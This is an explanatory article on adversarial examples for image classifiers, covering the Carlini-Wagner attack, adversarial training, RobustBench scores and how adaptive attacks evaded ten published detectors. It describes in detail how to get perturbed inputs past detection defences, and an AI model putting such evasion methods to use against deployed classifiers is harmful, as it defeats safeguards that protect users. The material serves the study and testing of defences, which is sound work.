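# Why adversarial examples are hard to recognise and to characterise

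## What is an adversarial example, and what would it take to recognise one?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a person would still give it the original label. In the usual example, an attacker alters the pixels of a cat photograph by amounts too small to notice, and an image classifier that labelled the original "cat" labels the altered copy "dog", often with high confidence. This change is called the perturbation. Researchers have found adversarial examples in nearly every domain where people use neural networks, but most of the evidence concerns image classifiers.

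Early work on the security of machine learning dealt mostly with linear classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) credits two 2013 papers, one by Biggio and colleagues and one by Szegedy and colleagues, with demonstrating adversarial attacks on neural networks. A long search for defences followed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a benchmark of those defences, counts more than 3,000 papers on the subject and adds that it is often unclear which approaches work and which only make models seem more robust than they are.

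Carlini and Wagner formally define adversarial examples relative to natural inputs, which are inputs created without hostile intent, such as the images in a training or test set. Suppose a network gives a natural input x its correct label l. A nearby input x′ is an untargeted adversarial example if the network gives it any label other than l, and a targeted one if the network gives it a particular wrong label t that the attacker chose in advance. Targeted attacks are harder because only one wrong label counts as success, whereas an untargeted attack on a network with ten classes can succeed with any of nine.

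### Measuring a small change

That formal definition uses "nearby" in place of human judgement, on the assumption that a small enough change to a picture leaves its content the same. Researchers therefore need a way to measure the size of a change.

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, here scaled from 0 to 1. Research in this field often uses three image sets. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures of ten kinds of object, including cats, dogs, trucks and airplanes, each 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, with 1,000 categories in its standard version. Its photographs are usually used at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each. Experiments on the two smaller sets take little compute, and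 much of the evidence comes from them. Carlini and Wagner caution against relying on MNIST alone, because its security properties differ somewhat from those of CIFAR-10.

The L2 distance between two images is the straight-line distance between them, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The L∞ distance (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single number. Two perturbations can rank in opposite orders under these measures. If an attacker changes one of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image from 0 to 1, both distances equal 1, and one pixel stands out sharply. If the attacker instead changes every number by 8/255, about 3% of the full range, the L∞ distance is only 0.031, while the L2 distance is 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.74. The faint overall change is therefore larger by L2 but smaller by L∞. A claim that a model resists small perturbations means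 little without a distance measure and a limit. On CIFAR-10 the most common limit is an L∞ distance of 8/255.

### How an attacker finds one

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The class with the highest score becomes the prediction. If a picture yields a logit of 8 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", with every other class far below, the network assigns roughly 95% to "cat" and 5% to "dog".

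The attack that Carlini and Wagner use treats the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. Writing Z for the logits and t for the target class, the attacker looks for the image x′ that minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The left-hand term is the squared L2 distance from the original, which keeps the perturbation small. The loss ℓ compares the target class's score with that of its strongest rival. It falls as the target's score rises relative to the rival's, and stops falling once the target leads by κ (kappa), a margin the attacker chooses. To minimise the sum, the attacker computes how it would respond to a slight change in each pixel value, moves all the values a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

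Suppose the target is "dog". The table follows the loss at three moments in the search; the probabilities leave out the other eight classes.

| Logit for "cat" | Logit for "dog" | Rival minus target | Loss if κ = 0 | Loss if κ = 2 | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5% |
| 6 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 62% |
| 5.5 | 7.5 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 88% |

The loss starts at 3. Once the logits reach 6 and 6.5, the network already classifies the input as "dog". With κ = 0 the loss can't fall any further, so the rest of the search only makes the perturbation smaller. With κ = 2 the loss can still fall from −0.5 to −2, and the search continues until the "dog" logit leads by 2. Carlini and Wagner therefore distinguish low-confidence adversarial examples, which barely cross into the target class, from high-confidence ones.

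The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms, and the attacker finds it by binary search. If c is too small, the distance term dominates and the label never changes, while too large a value moves the image further from the original than necessary. The loss uses logits because they usually vary by only one order of magnitude during a search, whereas probabilities can vary by several, and no single value of c would suit that range. The choice of loss also matters when an attacker faces a detector, a test that tries to tell adversarial inputs from natural ones and reject them, because the attacker has to write a new loss that covers the detector too. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious choice often made a detector look much more robust than it was.

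### What the attacker knows

How well a detector performs depends on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner, following Biggio and colleagues, distinguish three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector's full specification, including its trained parameters, and tries to fool both the classifier and the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute on separate data of similar size and quality, attack it, and hope that the resulting adversarial examples transfer to the real detector, since examples that fool one model tend to fool others.

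The cases are ordered by how much the attacker knows about the defence. A detector that misses a zero-knowledge attacker's examples has already failed, and an attack that fails with perfect knowledge will also fail with less. An attack that takes the defence into account is called an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner's tests of ten published detectors distinguish between catching a zero-knowledge attacker and catching an adaptive one.

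### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The main alternative to detection is to make the classifier answer correctly in spite of the perturbation. Adversarial training, which grew out of work by Goodfellow and colleagues and by Madry and colleagues, does this by training the model on perturbed inputs that it finds afresh at every step. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the aim as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

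$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part searches for the perturbation δ, within the limit, that maximises the network's error L on image x with true label y. The outer part adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimise the average of that worst error. In practice the inner search is approximate. Bartoldson and colleagues start from a random perturbation and take ten steps, each of which shifts every pixel value by 2/255 in whichever direction raises the error, and then pull back any value that is more than 8/255 from the original. A training step with a ten-step search takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

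*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the fraction of test images for which no perturbation within the limit produces a wrong label. Nobody can check every perturbation, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images the model still labels correctly. The resulting figure is an upper bound, because a stronger attack may cause errors on more images.

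Most groups use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and the RobustBench leaderboard collects the scores, along with any lower ones from further attacks. As of April 2026, the highest robust accuracy it lists for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255 is 73.71%. Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network achieved this after training on a set that included 300 million synthetic images, and it scores 93.68% on unaltered images. An undefended network scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. The oldest defended entry, Madry and colleagues' model from 2018, scores 44.04% under attack. The leaderboard seems to have changed little since April. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted the same 98 defended models in July, none newer than 2024, and estimated that they score on average 7.59 percentage points lower on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related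 design.

Two higher scores have been reported, but neither replaces 73.71%. MeanSparse, a modification of Bartoldson and colleagues' network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel ranks it first on that basis. A further attack that works around the added component lowers its score to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) reports 76.63% for a network of coupled oscillating units that start from random states. RobustBench does not accept randomised models because, as Croce and colleagues explain, randomness often makes attacks harder to compute without making the model much more robust. Habibi and colleagues themselves found that adversarial examples made for an ordinary network lowered their network's score to 70.59%. An attack that needs no access to a model's internals should not beat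 one with full access, so the attack behind the 76.63% was probably too weak.

The 73.71% may, however, understate how close the best model comes to human performance. The network fails on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and its score on unaltered images implies that it gets about 632 of those wrong without any attack. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the attacked versions of all 2,629 to three members of their own team and to GPT-4, a language model that can also read images. They accepted an image as valid if two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. They found 727 images that no longer fitted their labels by that rule. Some showed nothing recognisable, and in 39% of the 727, most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. All 727 are within the 8/255 limit, but they are not adversarial examples, because people would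 not give them the original label either. Excluding them raises the network's score to 79.49%. The estimate is rough, since there were only four raters and three were on the team, but it is enough to show that a distance limit is an imperfect substitute for human judgement, at least when the attacked network is already robust.

### Three separate tasks

Whether adversarial examples can be recognised is really several questions, and an answer to one may be no help with another.

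The most direct form of recognition is telling whether a given input is adversarial. The definition compares the altered input x′ with the original x, but a detector receives only x′. It cannot measure the perturbation, so it has to rely on some trace in x′ or in the network's response to it. It must also avoid flagging natural inputs. Suppose one input in a thousand is adversarial, and a detector flags 99% of adversarial inputs and 1% of natural ones. Among 100,000 inputs, it will flag 99 adversarial and 999 natural ones, so about ten in every eleven flags are false alarms.

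Characterising adversarial examples is a different task from recognising them. It means saying what they have in common, such as whether the perturbations are real patterns in the data or accidents of one trained model. A good characterisation may not provide a way to detect them. For example, a property that is visible only after subtracting the original image from the altered one would describe the perturbations well, but it would be useless to someone who has only the altered image.

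Prediction means identifying which inputs and which models will fail before anyone attacks them. For the undefended network on RobustBench, predicting which inputs will fail is trivial because every test image does. Knowing this does not help distinguish an altered image from an untouched one. Prediction is no longer trivial for a network that withstands the attack on 73.71% of images, because the score gives the share of images that fail but does not identify them.

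## Do adversarial images share a property that sets them apart from natural images?

In 2016 and 2017 several research groups proposed detectors that looked for a property supposedly shared by all adversarial images. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) gave a geometric argument in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. Only a tiny share of all possible grids of pixels look like photographs, and researchers often picture these natural images as a thin curved surface, the data manifold, inside the space of all possible images. Moving along the surface can change what an image shows, but an adversarial perturbation doesn't, so Feinman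 and colleagues inferred that it must push the image off the surface.

Neither argument shows what the difference looks like, or whether a detector could measure it from a single image. Carlini and Wagner tested this experimentally. They used the optimisation attack described above against each of the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on detection.

### The ten detectors

Three of the ten detectors are neural networks trained to recognise adversarial images. Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to tell adversarial images from natural ones. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small network to the classifier's inner layers.

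Three more papers use principal component analysis, which re-describes data by the directions along which it varies most. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) applies it to the image itself. Bhagoji and colleagues use it to discard most of the image and classify the rest. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016) applies it to the values inside the network, and uses a chain of simple classifiers that accepts an image only if every classifier accepts it.

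Of the remaining four, one is a statistical test on whole sets of images, from Grosse and colleagues. Two are measurements from Feinman and colleagues, of how typical an image is to the network and how much the network's answer varies. The last is a slight blur, from Li and Li, intended to remove the perturbation.

The table gives Carlini and Wagner's results. "Caught" is the share of adversarial images that a detector flags, and "false positives" is the share of natural images that it flags. An attacker who knew the detector nearly always succeeded, so the useful measure for those attacks is how much larger the perturbation had to be. The table gives the mean L2 distance from the original image, first without the detector and then with it.

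| Detector | Supposed mark | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | Patterns in the pixels | MNIST: 98.5% caught. CIFAR-10: 70% caught at 40% false positives | Always succeeded. MNIST: 2.05 to 2.26. CIFAR-10: under 5% further |
| Separate network | Patterns in the pixels | MNIST: 98% caught. CIFAR-10: 70% caught at 40% false positives | Always succeeded. MNIST: 2.05 to 2.31. CIFAR-10: under 5% further |
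| Inner-layer network | Patterns in the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10: 81% caught at 28% false positives | CIFAR-10: 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Image components | Unusual late principal components | Worked on MNIST. CIFAR-10: no difference to detect | Evaded by leaving the late components alone |
| Reduced image | Perturbations that need the late components | Not tested | MNIST: up to nearly 3 times further, but still easier to attack than an ordinary convolutional network |
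| Inner-layer components | Unusual principal components in the inner layers | First stage caught 62% at 37% false positives on MNIST, 56% at 40% on CIFAR-10 | Not tested |
| Two-sample test | A set of images with a different distribution | No difference in 100 MNIST or 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Not tested |
| Density | Low density in the last hidden layer | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 2.05 to 3.81 |
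| Dropout | Answers that vary when parts of the network switch off | 75% caught on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success. MNIST: 2.05 to 3.68. CIFAR-10: about fivefold, to 1.1 |
| Blur | Perturbations that do not survive blurring | 80% of low-confidence examples no longer misclassified | No further than without the blur |

Carlini and Wagner did not run an informed attack on the inner-layer components or the two-sample test, since both had already failed against an attacker who didn't know they were there. They also had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the original researchers had not released their code, and a rebuilt detector may perform worse than the original. This could affect mostly the column for the unaware attacker, because the attacks in the last column succeed for a reason that has little to do with how well the detector was built.

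A detector computes a score from the image and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. If the score changes smoothly with the pixel values, an attacker who knows the formula can calculate which small pixel changes will lower it, just as with the classifier's own loss. Evading the detector then becomes one more condition in the same search. For detectors that are neural networks, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and detector into one function with an eleventh class, "adversarial", whose score is the highest ordinary logit multiplied by one plus the detector's output. Suppose the highest logit is 8, for "dog". If the detector outputs 0.5, which means "adversarial", the eleventh class scores 12 and the merged function returns "adversarial". If the detector outputs −0.5, the eleventh class scores 4 and the function returns "dog". The attacker runs the usual attack on the merged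 function with "dog" as the target, and any image that succeeds fools both networks. As Metzen and colleagues observe, these images are a subset of those that fool the classifier. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers to adjust, and one extra condition seems to leave plenty of solutions close to the original.

### Principal components and MNIST's blank borders

Principal component analysis turns the 784 pixel values of an MNIST digit into 784 other numbers, called components. The first is the digit's position along the direction in which the training digits vary most, the second is its position along the next most variable direction, and so on, down to directions in which the training digits hardly vary. Hendrycks and Gimpel divided each component by its typical spread, a step called whitening, and found that adversarial images had consistently greater variance in the later components than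 natural images. They used that variance alone to test whether an image was adversarial.

Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST. They measured the average magnitude of each component in natural and adversarial digits, and found no difference in the early components and a large one in the late components. They traced this difference to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero because every MNIST digit is centred. The last 74 components consist almost entirely of border pixels and together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training set. A typical attack changes every pixel slightly, including those at the border, so it produces values in these components that natural digits almost never have. Whitening magnifies these values because it divides each component by its spread, which is close to zero for these components.

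The mark therefore came from the blank frame added when the MNIST images were prepared. Photographs have no such frame, and when Carlini and Wagner repeated the measurement on CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural images. Even on MNIST, an attacker can avoid the mark by changing only the early principal components.

The detector of Bhagoji and colleagues also tests whether adversarial perturbations depend on the late components. Their classifier receives only the first few components, so perturbations in the later ones can't affect it. If attacks depended on those later components, attacking this classifier should take a far larger change. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 versions, which kept between 9 and 784 components. The hardest to attack kept 25, and needed perturbations nearly three times as large as the version that kept all 784. But these were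 simple fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. An ordinary convolutional network, the standard type for images, was more accurate and harder to attack, even with no defence. To separate the effect of the components from that of the network design, Carlini and Wagner also trained convolutional networks on images rebuilt from a limited number of components. These were no harder to attack than one trained on the original images, so the late components can't be what makes the attack work.

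### Density in the last hidden layer

Feinman and colleagues looked for the mark inside the classifier. The last hidden layer turns an image into a list of activations, from which the network computes its logits, and images of the same kind tend to have similar activations. If an adversarial image of a cat has left the region of the cats without properly entering that of the dogs, its activations should lie in sparsely populated territory. Writing φ(x) for the activations and X_t for the training images of the class t that the network predicts, they estimated the density around an image as

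$$\hat K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Each training image adds an amount that shrinks quickly with distance. One at distance σ adds 0.37, one at 2σ adds 0.02, and one at 3σ adds about 0.0001. The sum is large if many training images of the predicted class are close by. The detector flags an image whose density is below a threshold.

Carlini and Wagner compared each CIFAR-10 test image with the closest adversarial example they could find, and the adversarial image had the higher density in 80% of cases. By this measure, a cat image altered to be classified as a dog was usually a more typical "dog" than the original was a typical "cat". A detector that flags low densities can't work on such images. Flagging high densities instead wouldn't obviously help either, because the 80% comes from comparing each adversarial image with its original,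 which a detector doesn't have.

Feinman and colleagues had measured the opposite on the same data set. Depending on the attack, between 70% and 99% of their adversarial CIFAR-10 images had a lower density than the originals. The figure was 92% for a version of Carlini and Wagner's own attack that is designed to change few pixels. Its perturbations had a mean L2 distance of 2.70, about sixteen times the 0.169 that Carlini and Wagner needed against an undefended network. Size is probably not the whole explanation, because another attack stopped as soon as the label changed, at a mean distance of 0.48, and 76% of its images still had lower densities. Feinman and colleagues' network was also less accurate on natural images, at 82.6% against 91.5% for Carlini and Wagner's. Since both the network and the attack differed between the two papers, we can't tell which one reversed the result, but a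 difference in density that reverses with the choice of network or attack isn't a property of adversarial images in general.

The density detector worked on MNIST against an attacker who ignored it. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner added a second penalty to the loss, which reached zero only when the adversarial image had a higher density than half of the training images. They started from an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector would usually catch, and adjusted it until the penalty was zero. The mean distance from the original image rose from 2.05 to 3.81, the largest they report for an informed attack on any of the ten detectors, and at that distance people can begin to see that something is wrong with the image. The attacker didn't need the defender's training images. When Carlini and Wagner gave the defender 95% of the training set and built the attacker's density estimate from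 the other 5%, the attack succeeded at the same distance.

### A detector on the inner layers

Metzen and colleagues trained a small network to detect adversarial images without specifying which features it should use. The network branches off from the middle of a trained classifier, takes the values at that point as its input, and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial. They trained it on CIFAR-10 images paired with adversarial copies and left the classifier unchanged. Its accuracy exceeded 90% against every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 10%. They took this as evidence that adversarial perturbations are regular enough for a network to learn.

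Carlini and Wagner's copy also did well at first, catching 99% of the adversarial images produced by two simple attacks. One was the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step and shifts every pixel value by the same amount in whichever direction raises the classifier's error. The other, JSMA, changes a few pixels by a large amount. Against Carlini and Wagner's own attack, the best detector they could train caught 81% of the adversarial images and also flagged 28% of natural ones. That attack searches for the smallest change that works. The changes it found were so small (an L2 distance of 0.169) that, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, they would shift each pixel value by less than one of the 255 steps of brightness. Metzen and colleagues had already found that a detector trained on large perturbations did poorly on smaller ones.

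Some of the drop may come from the training, however. Carlini and Wagner report that the detector was very difficult to train, and that they tried several optimisers, settings and starting values. Metzen and colleagues had a similar problem on ten classes of ImageNet. A detector trained on a mild attack did no better than chance, while one trained on a stronger version of the same attack recognised the mild version with 78% accuracy. The mild attack's images therefore contained a pattern that the first detector had not learned.

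An attacker who knows the detector can design images to evade it. Metzen and colleagues tried an attack that divided its effort between fooling the classifier and fooling the detector. With the right balance, it cut the classifier's accuracy below 30% and left the detector close to guessing. They then hardened the detector by training it on fresh attacks of this kind, and its accuracy stayed above 70%, where guessing would score 50%. Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector trained only on a fixed set of adversarial examples, so their result doesn't directly cover the hardened one. Their attack defeated the detector completely, and the mean distance from the original images rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227. That is still only about one step of brightness for each number in the image, and the images looked the same as the originals. They also trained two detectors on separate halves of the training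 data. On MNIST, 84% of low-confidence adversarial examples made for one detector also fooled the other. With high-confidence examples, the rate rose to 98% and the distance increased by a further 28%.

### Dropout, the best of the ten

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. Feinman and colleagues left it on and passed the same image through the network many times, each time with a different random selection missing. They expected the answer for a natural image to stay much the same and the answer for an adversarial image to waver. If F_r(x) is the list of class probabilities on run r, the uncertainty over L runs is

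$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\|^2 .$$

If every run gives "cat" a probability of 1, both terms equal 1 and the uncertainty is 0. If half of the runs give "cat" a probability of 1 and the other half give "dog" a probability of 1, the first term is still 1, but the averaged probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. The second term is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the uncertainty is 0.5. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and flagged any image with an uncertainty above 0.02.

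This detector held up best against an attacker who didn't know about it, and unlike most of the others it did better on CIFAR-10, where it caught 95%, than on MNIST, where it caught 75%. But Feinman and colleagues had already reported results for one attack that rarely raised uncertainty on CIFAR-10. The attack kept altering the image well after the label had changed, so the image ended up far inside the wrong class. Only 4% of the resulting CIFAR-10 images had a higher uncertainty than their originals, which shows that a network can misclassify an image without being uncertain about it. Their detector still caught most of these images because it combined uncertainty with density, and 99% of the images had a lower density than their originals.

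Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack merged the classifier and the detector into one function, as before, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. A researcher who stopped there could have reported a fairly robust defence. The attack failed for a numerical reason, which was that the uncertainty depends on probabilities rather than logits, so no single value of the constant c suited the whole search. They therefore dropped the uncertainty from the attack. They sampled a number of networks, each with a different fixed selection of units switched off, and looked for an image that all of them assigned to the target class. An image that fools enough of these networks will probably fool a network with any other random selection, in which case the answers agree and the uncertainty is low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

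The perturbations had to be considerably larger. On MNIST the mean distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people notice. Spread evenly, that distance shifts each pixel by about 33 of the 255 steps of brightness. On CIFAR-10 the mean distance rose about fivefold, to 1.1, which spread evenly shifts each colour value by about 5 steps, and the change remained imperceptible. It was still very small after the increase because the undefended CIFAR-10 network could be fooled by a negligible change.

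Carlini and Wagner explain this difficulty by comparing it with transfer. An attacker who doesn't know which units dropout will remove is in much the same position as one who has no access to the network, since both must fool networks they have never examined. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples that transfer between networks need about four times the distance of those that don't. Dropout made an attack with full knowledge nearly as hard as an attack without access, and it is the only one of the ten methods that Carlini and Wagner do not regard as completely broken. They considered randomisation the most promising direction for further work, but thought it would detect attacks reliably only if someone also found a way to stop adversarial examples from transferring.

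### Comparing whole sets of images

The detectors described so far all judge one image at a time. Grosse and colleagues use a two-sample test for an easier task. The test compares a set of images known to be natural with a second set, which is either all natural or all adversarial, to determine which kind the second set is. A difference too faint to detect in a single image might be detectable across many.

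The test computes the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two sets are. It compares the images pair by pair with a similarity function, and the discrepancy is large if images resemble members of their own set more than members of the other. To check whether the result could be due to chance, the test pools the images, splits them at random into two new sets and recomputes the discrepancy, repeating this many times. The original sets are taken to follow different distributions if their discrepancy is larger than at least 95% of the random ones. Grosse and colleagues reported that 50 adversarial inputs were often enough to detect a difference on handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data. They had used simpler attacks, and they acknowledge in a footnote that optimisation-based attacks defeat their approach.

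The test found no difference between natural images and those made with Carlini and Wagner's attack in sets of 100 from MNIST. It also found none on CIFAR-10, even in a set of 10,000, the whole test set. Carlini and Wagner considered this one of the most powerful tests available for data with many dimensions, so they argued that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples.

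Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) later repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* and got the same negative result. They then modified the similarity function, which had compared only raw pixels, to also compare activations from a late layer of the classifier. With sets of 500 images, the modified test detected the difference between natural and adversarial images. The earlier experiment with 10,000 images therefore shows only that one particular comparison of pixels failed to detect the perturbations, not that natural and adversarial images follow the same distribution.

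### What the ten failures establish

Carlini and Wagner conclude that there are so far "no known intrinsic properties" that separate adversarial examples from ordinary images. Each of the ten detectors depended on the claim that adversarial images have some particular property, and producing adversarial images without that property is enough to refute the claim. Refuting these ten claims does not show that every other such claim is false. Proving that no distinguishing property exists would require ruling out everything a detector could compute from an image, which Carlini and Wagner did not attempt.

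By definition, a network labels every adversarial image differently from how a person would, but a detector can't use this property without the person's label. A mark is of practical interest only if a machine can check it from the image alone and it survives an attacker's attempts to remove it. Attackers could avoid leaving any of the marks, although several did appear in the images of one attack on one data set. For example, networks trained on fast gradient sign images detected nearly all of them, and border pixels revealed attacks on MNIST.

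Some of the detectors did make attacks harder. On MNIST, the density and dropout detectors forced the attacker to make changes almost twice as large, big enough that a person might notice them. Carlini and Wagner suspect that density works there because it amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares an image with the most similar training examples. Earlier work had found that a closely related method protects MNIST well. On CIFAR-10 the density detector was useless, and most of the others that had made attacks harder on MNIST made less difference. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend testing every new detector on more than MNIST, with a strong attack, and against an attacker who knows how the detector works. Most of the seven original papers had not done all of this.

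### False positives when attacks are rare

Carlini and Wagner also ask researchers to report false positives separately, because accuracy alone doesn't show how common they are. For example, on a test set with equal numbers of natural and adversarial images, a detector could reach 60% accuracy by catching 20% of the adversarial images with no false positives, which would be useful. It could also reach 60% by catching every adversarial image but flagging 80% of the natural ones, which would make it worthless.

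Outside the laboratory, the two kinds of image are unlikely to arrive in equal numbers. If a share p of all images is adversarial, and a detector flags a share t of the adversarial images and a share f of the natural ones, then the share of its flags that are correct is

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

If one image in a thousand is adversarial, 100,000 images include 100 adversarial ones. The inner-layer detector, with t = 81% and f = 28%, flags 81 of them and misses 19. It also flags 28% of the 99,900 natural images, which is 27,972. So about one flagged image in 346 is adversarial. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of adversarial images, and for the imaginary detector from the earlier example, which catches 99% of adversarial images and wrongly flags 1% of natural ones.

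| Share of images that are adversarial | Correct flags, 81% caught at 28% false positives | Correct flags, 99% caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 99% |
| 10% | 24% | 92% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 9% |

In the top row, which matches the usual laboratory test, even the weaker detector looks adequate. It performs just as well in the rows below, but there are more natural images to raise false alarms. If one image in a thousand is adversarial and the operator wants half of the flags to be correct, a detector that catches 81% of adversarial images can flag at most about 0.08% of natural ones. Carlini and Wagner suggest that researchers report at least the share of adversarial images caught at a 1% false positive rate, but even that rate would be too high here.

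The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds. Metzen and colleagues suggest that a partly autonomous system could hand control to a person when its detector flags an input. At a false-positive rate of 28%, such a system would hand over control on more than a quarter of natural images, even without an attacker. Chaining detectors makes this worse if an image must pass all of them. Chaining made sense for Li and Li because the first stage of their chain had no false positives in their own tests. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, however, that stage wrongly rejected 37% of natural MNIST images. Five independent stages of that quality would reject about 90% of natural images. For the full chain, Carlini and Wagner measured rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

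Testing images in batches limits false alarms but works poorly when adversarial images are rare. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-sample test that wrongly flags at most about 5% of clean batches. It flagged every batch of 50 CIFAR-10 images when all 50 were adversarial, but only 35% of batches when 10 were. If one image in a thousand is adversarial, about 95% of batches of this size contain no adversarial images, and nearly all the rest contain just one. Such a test can detect an attacker who sends many adversarial images close together, but it is unlikely to detect one who sends a single image. When it does flag a batch, it can't identify which image to reject.

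## Is detecting adversarial examples easier than classifying them correctly?

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that there is a limit to how much easier detection can be than correct classification. Many researchers have assumed that detection is easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an altered picture of a cat, while a classifier has to recognise the cat in spite of the perturbation. Tramèr showed that anyone with a detector that withstands perturbations up to a certain size can turn it into a classifier that withstands perturbations half as large, without new training data. The resulting classifier is far too slow to use, but researchers can still use the proof to check whether the claims for a detector are plausible.

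### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as a single function f, which either returns a label or rejects the input. The function is robust on a natural image x with label y, at distance ε, if it labels x itself correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered image within ε of x. The condition on x rules out a detector that simply rejects everything. The share of images on which f is robust in this sense is its robust accuracy with detection:

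$$A_{\text{det}}(\varepsilon)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)=y \ \text{ and } \ f(\hat x)\in\{y,\text{reject}\}\ \text{ for every } \hat x \text{ with } d(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon\big].$$

The new classifier must always return a label. It handles an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, as follows:

1. Run f on x̂. If f returns a label, return the same label.
2. If f rejects x̂, search everything within ε/2 of x̂ for a point that f accepts, and return the label f gives that point.
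3. If there is no such point, guess.

Suppose an input is a single number instead of an image, and the natural input is 10, with the label "cat". The detector is robust at a distance of 4, so it either labels an input between 6 and 14 "cat" or rejects it. Say it accepts everything from 9 to 11 as "cat", rejects everything else between 6 and 14, and labels everything above 14 "dog". An attacker who can move the input by 2 changes 10 to 12, which the detector rejects. The classifier then searches within 2 of 12, from 10 to 14, for a point the detector accepts. It must find one, because the range includes the original input, 10. Any accepted point it finds will have the label "cat", even if it isn't the original, because the whole range is within 4 of 10.

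If the attacker can move the input by 3, the guarantee no longer holds. A search of the same width around 13 covers 11 to 15, so the classifier may pick a point above 14 and answer "dog".

For images, the argument relies on the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. If x′ is the accepted point, then

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon .$$

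The L2 and L∞ distances both obey this rule. Attacks that place a sticker in the picture are usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels covered, which doesn't obey it, so the proof doesn't extend to these attacks.

Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect one or two flipped bits because the result is not a valid message, but it can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message. Here too, the receiver can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

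The construction also works in the other direction. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can search within ε/2 of an input for any point that the classifier labels differently, and reject the input if it finds one. In the example, such a classifier labels every point from 8 to 12 "cat". If an attacker moves the input from 10 to 14 and the classifier labels 14 "dog", the detector searches from 12 to 16, finds the "cat" label at 12, and rejects the input.

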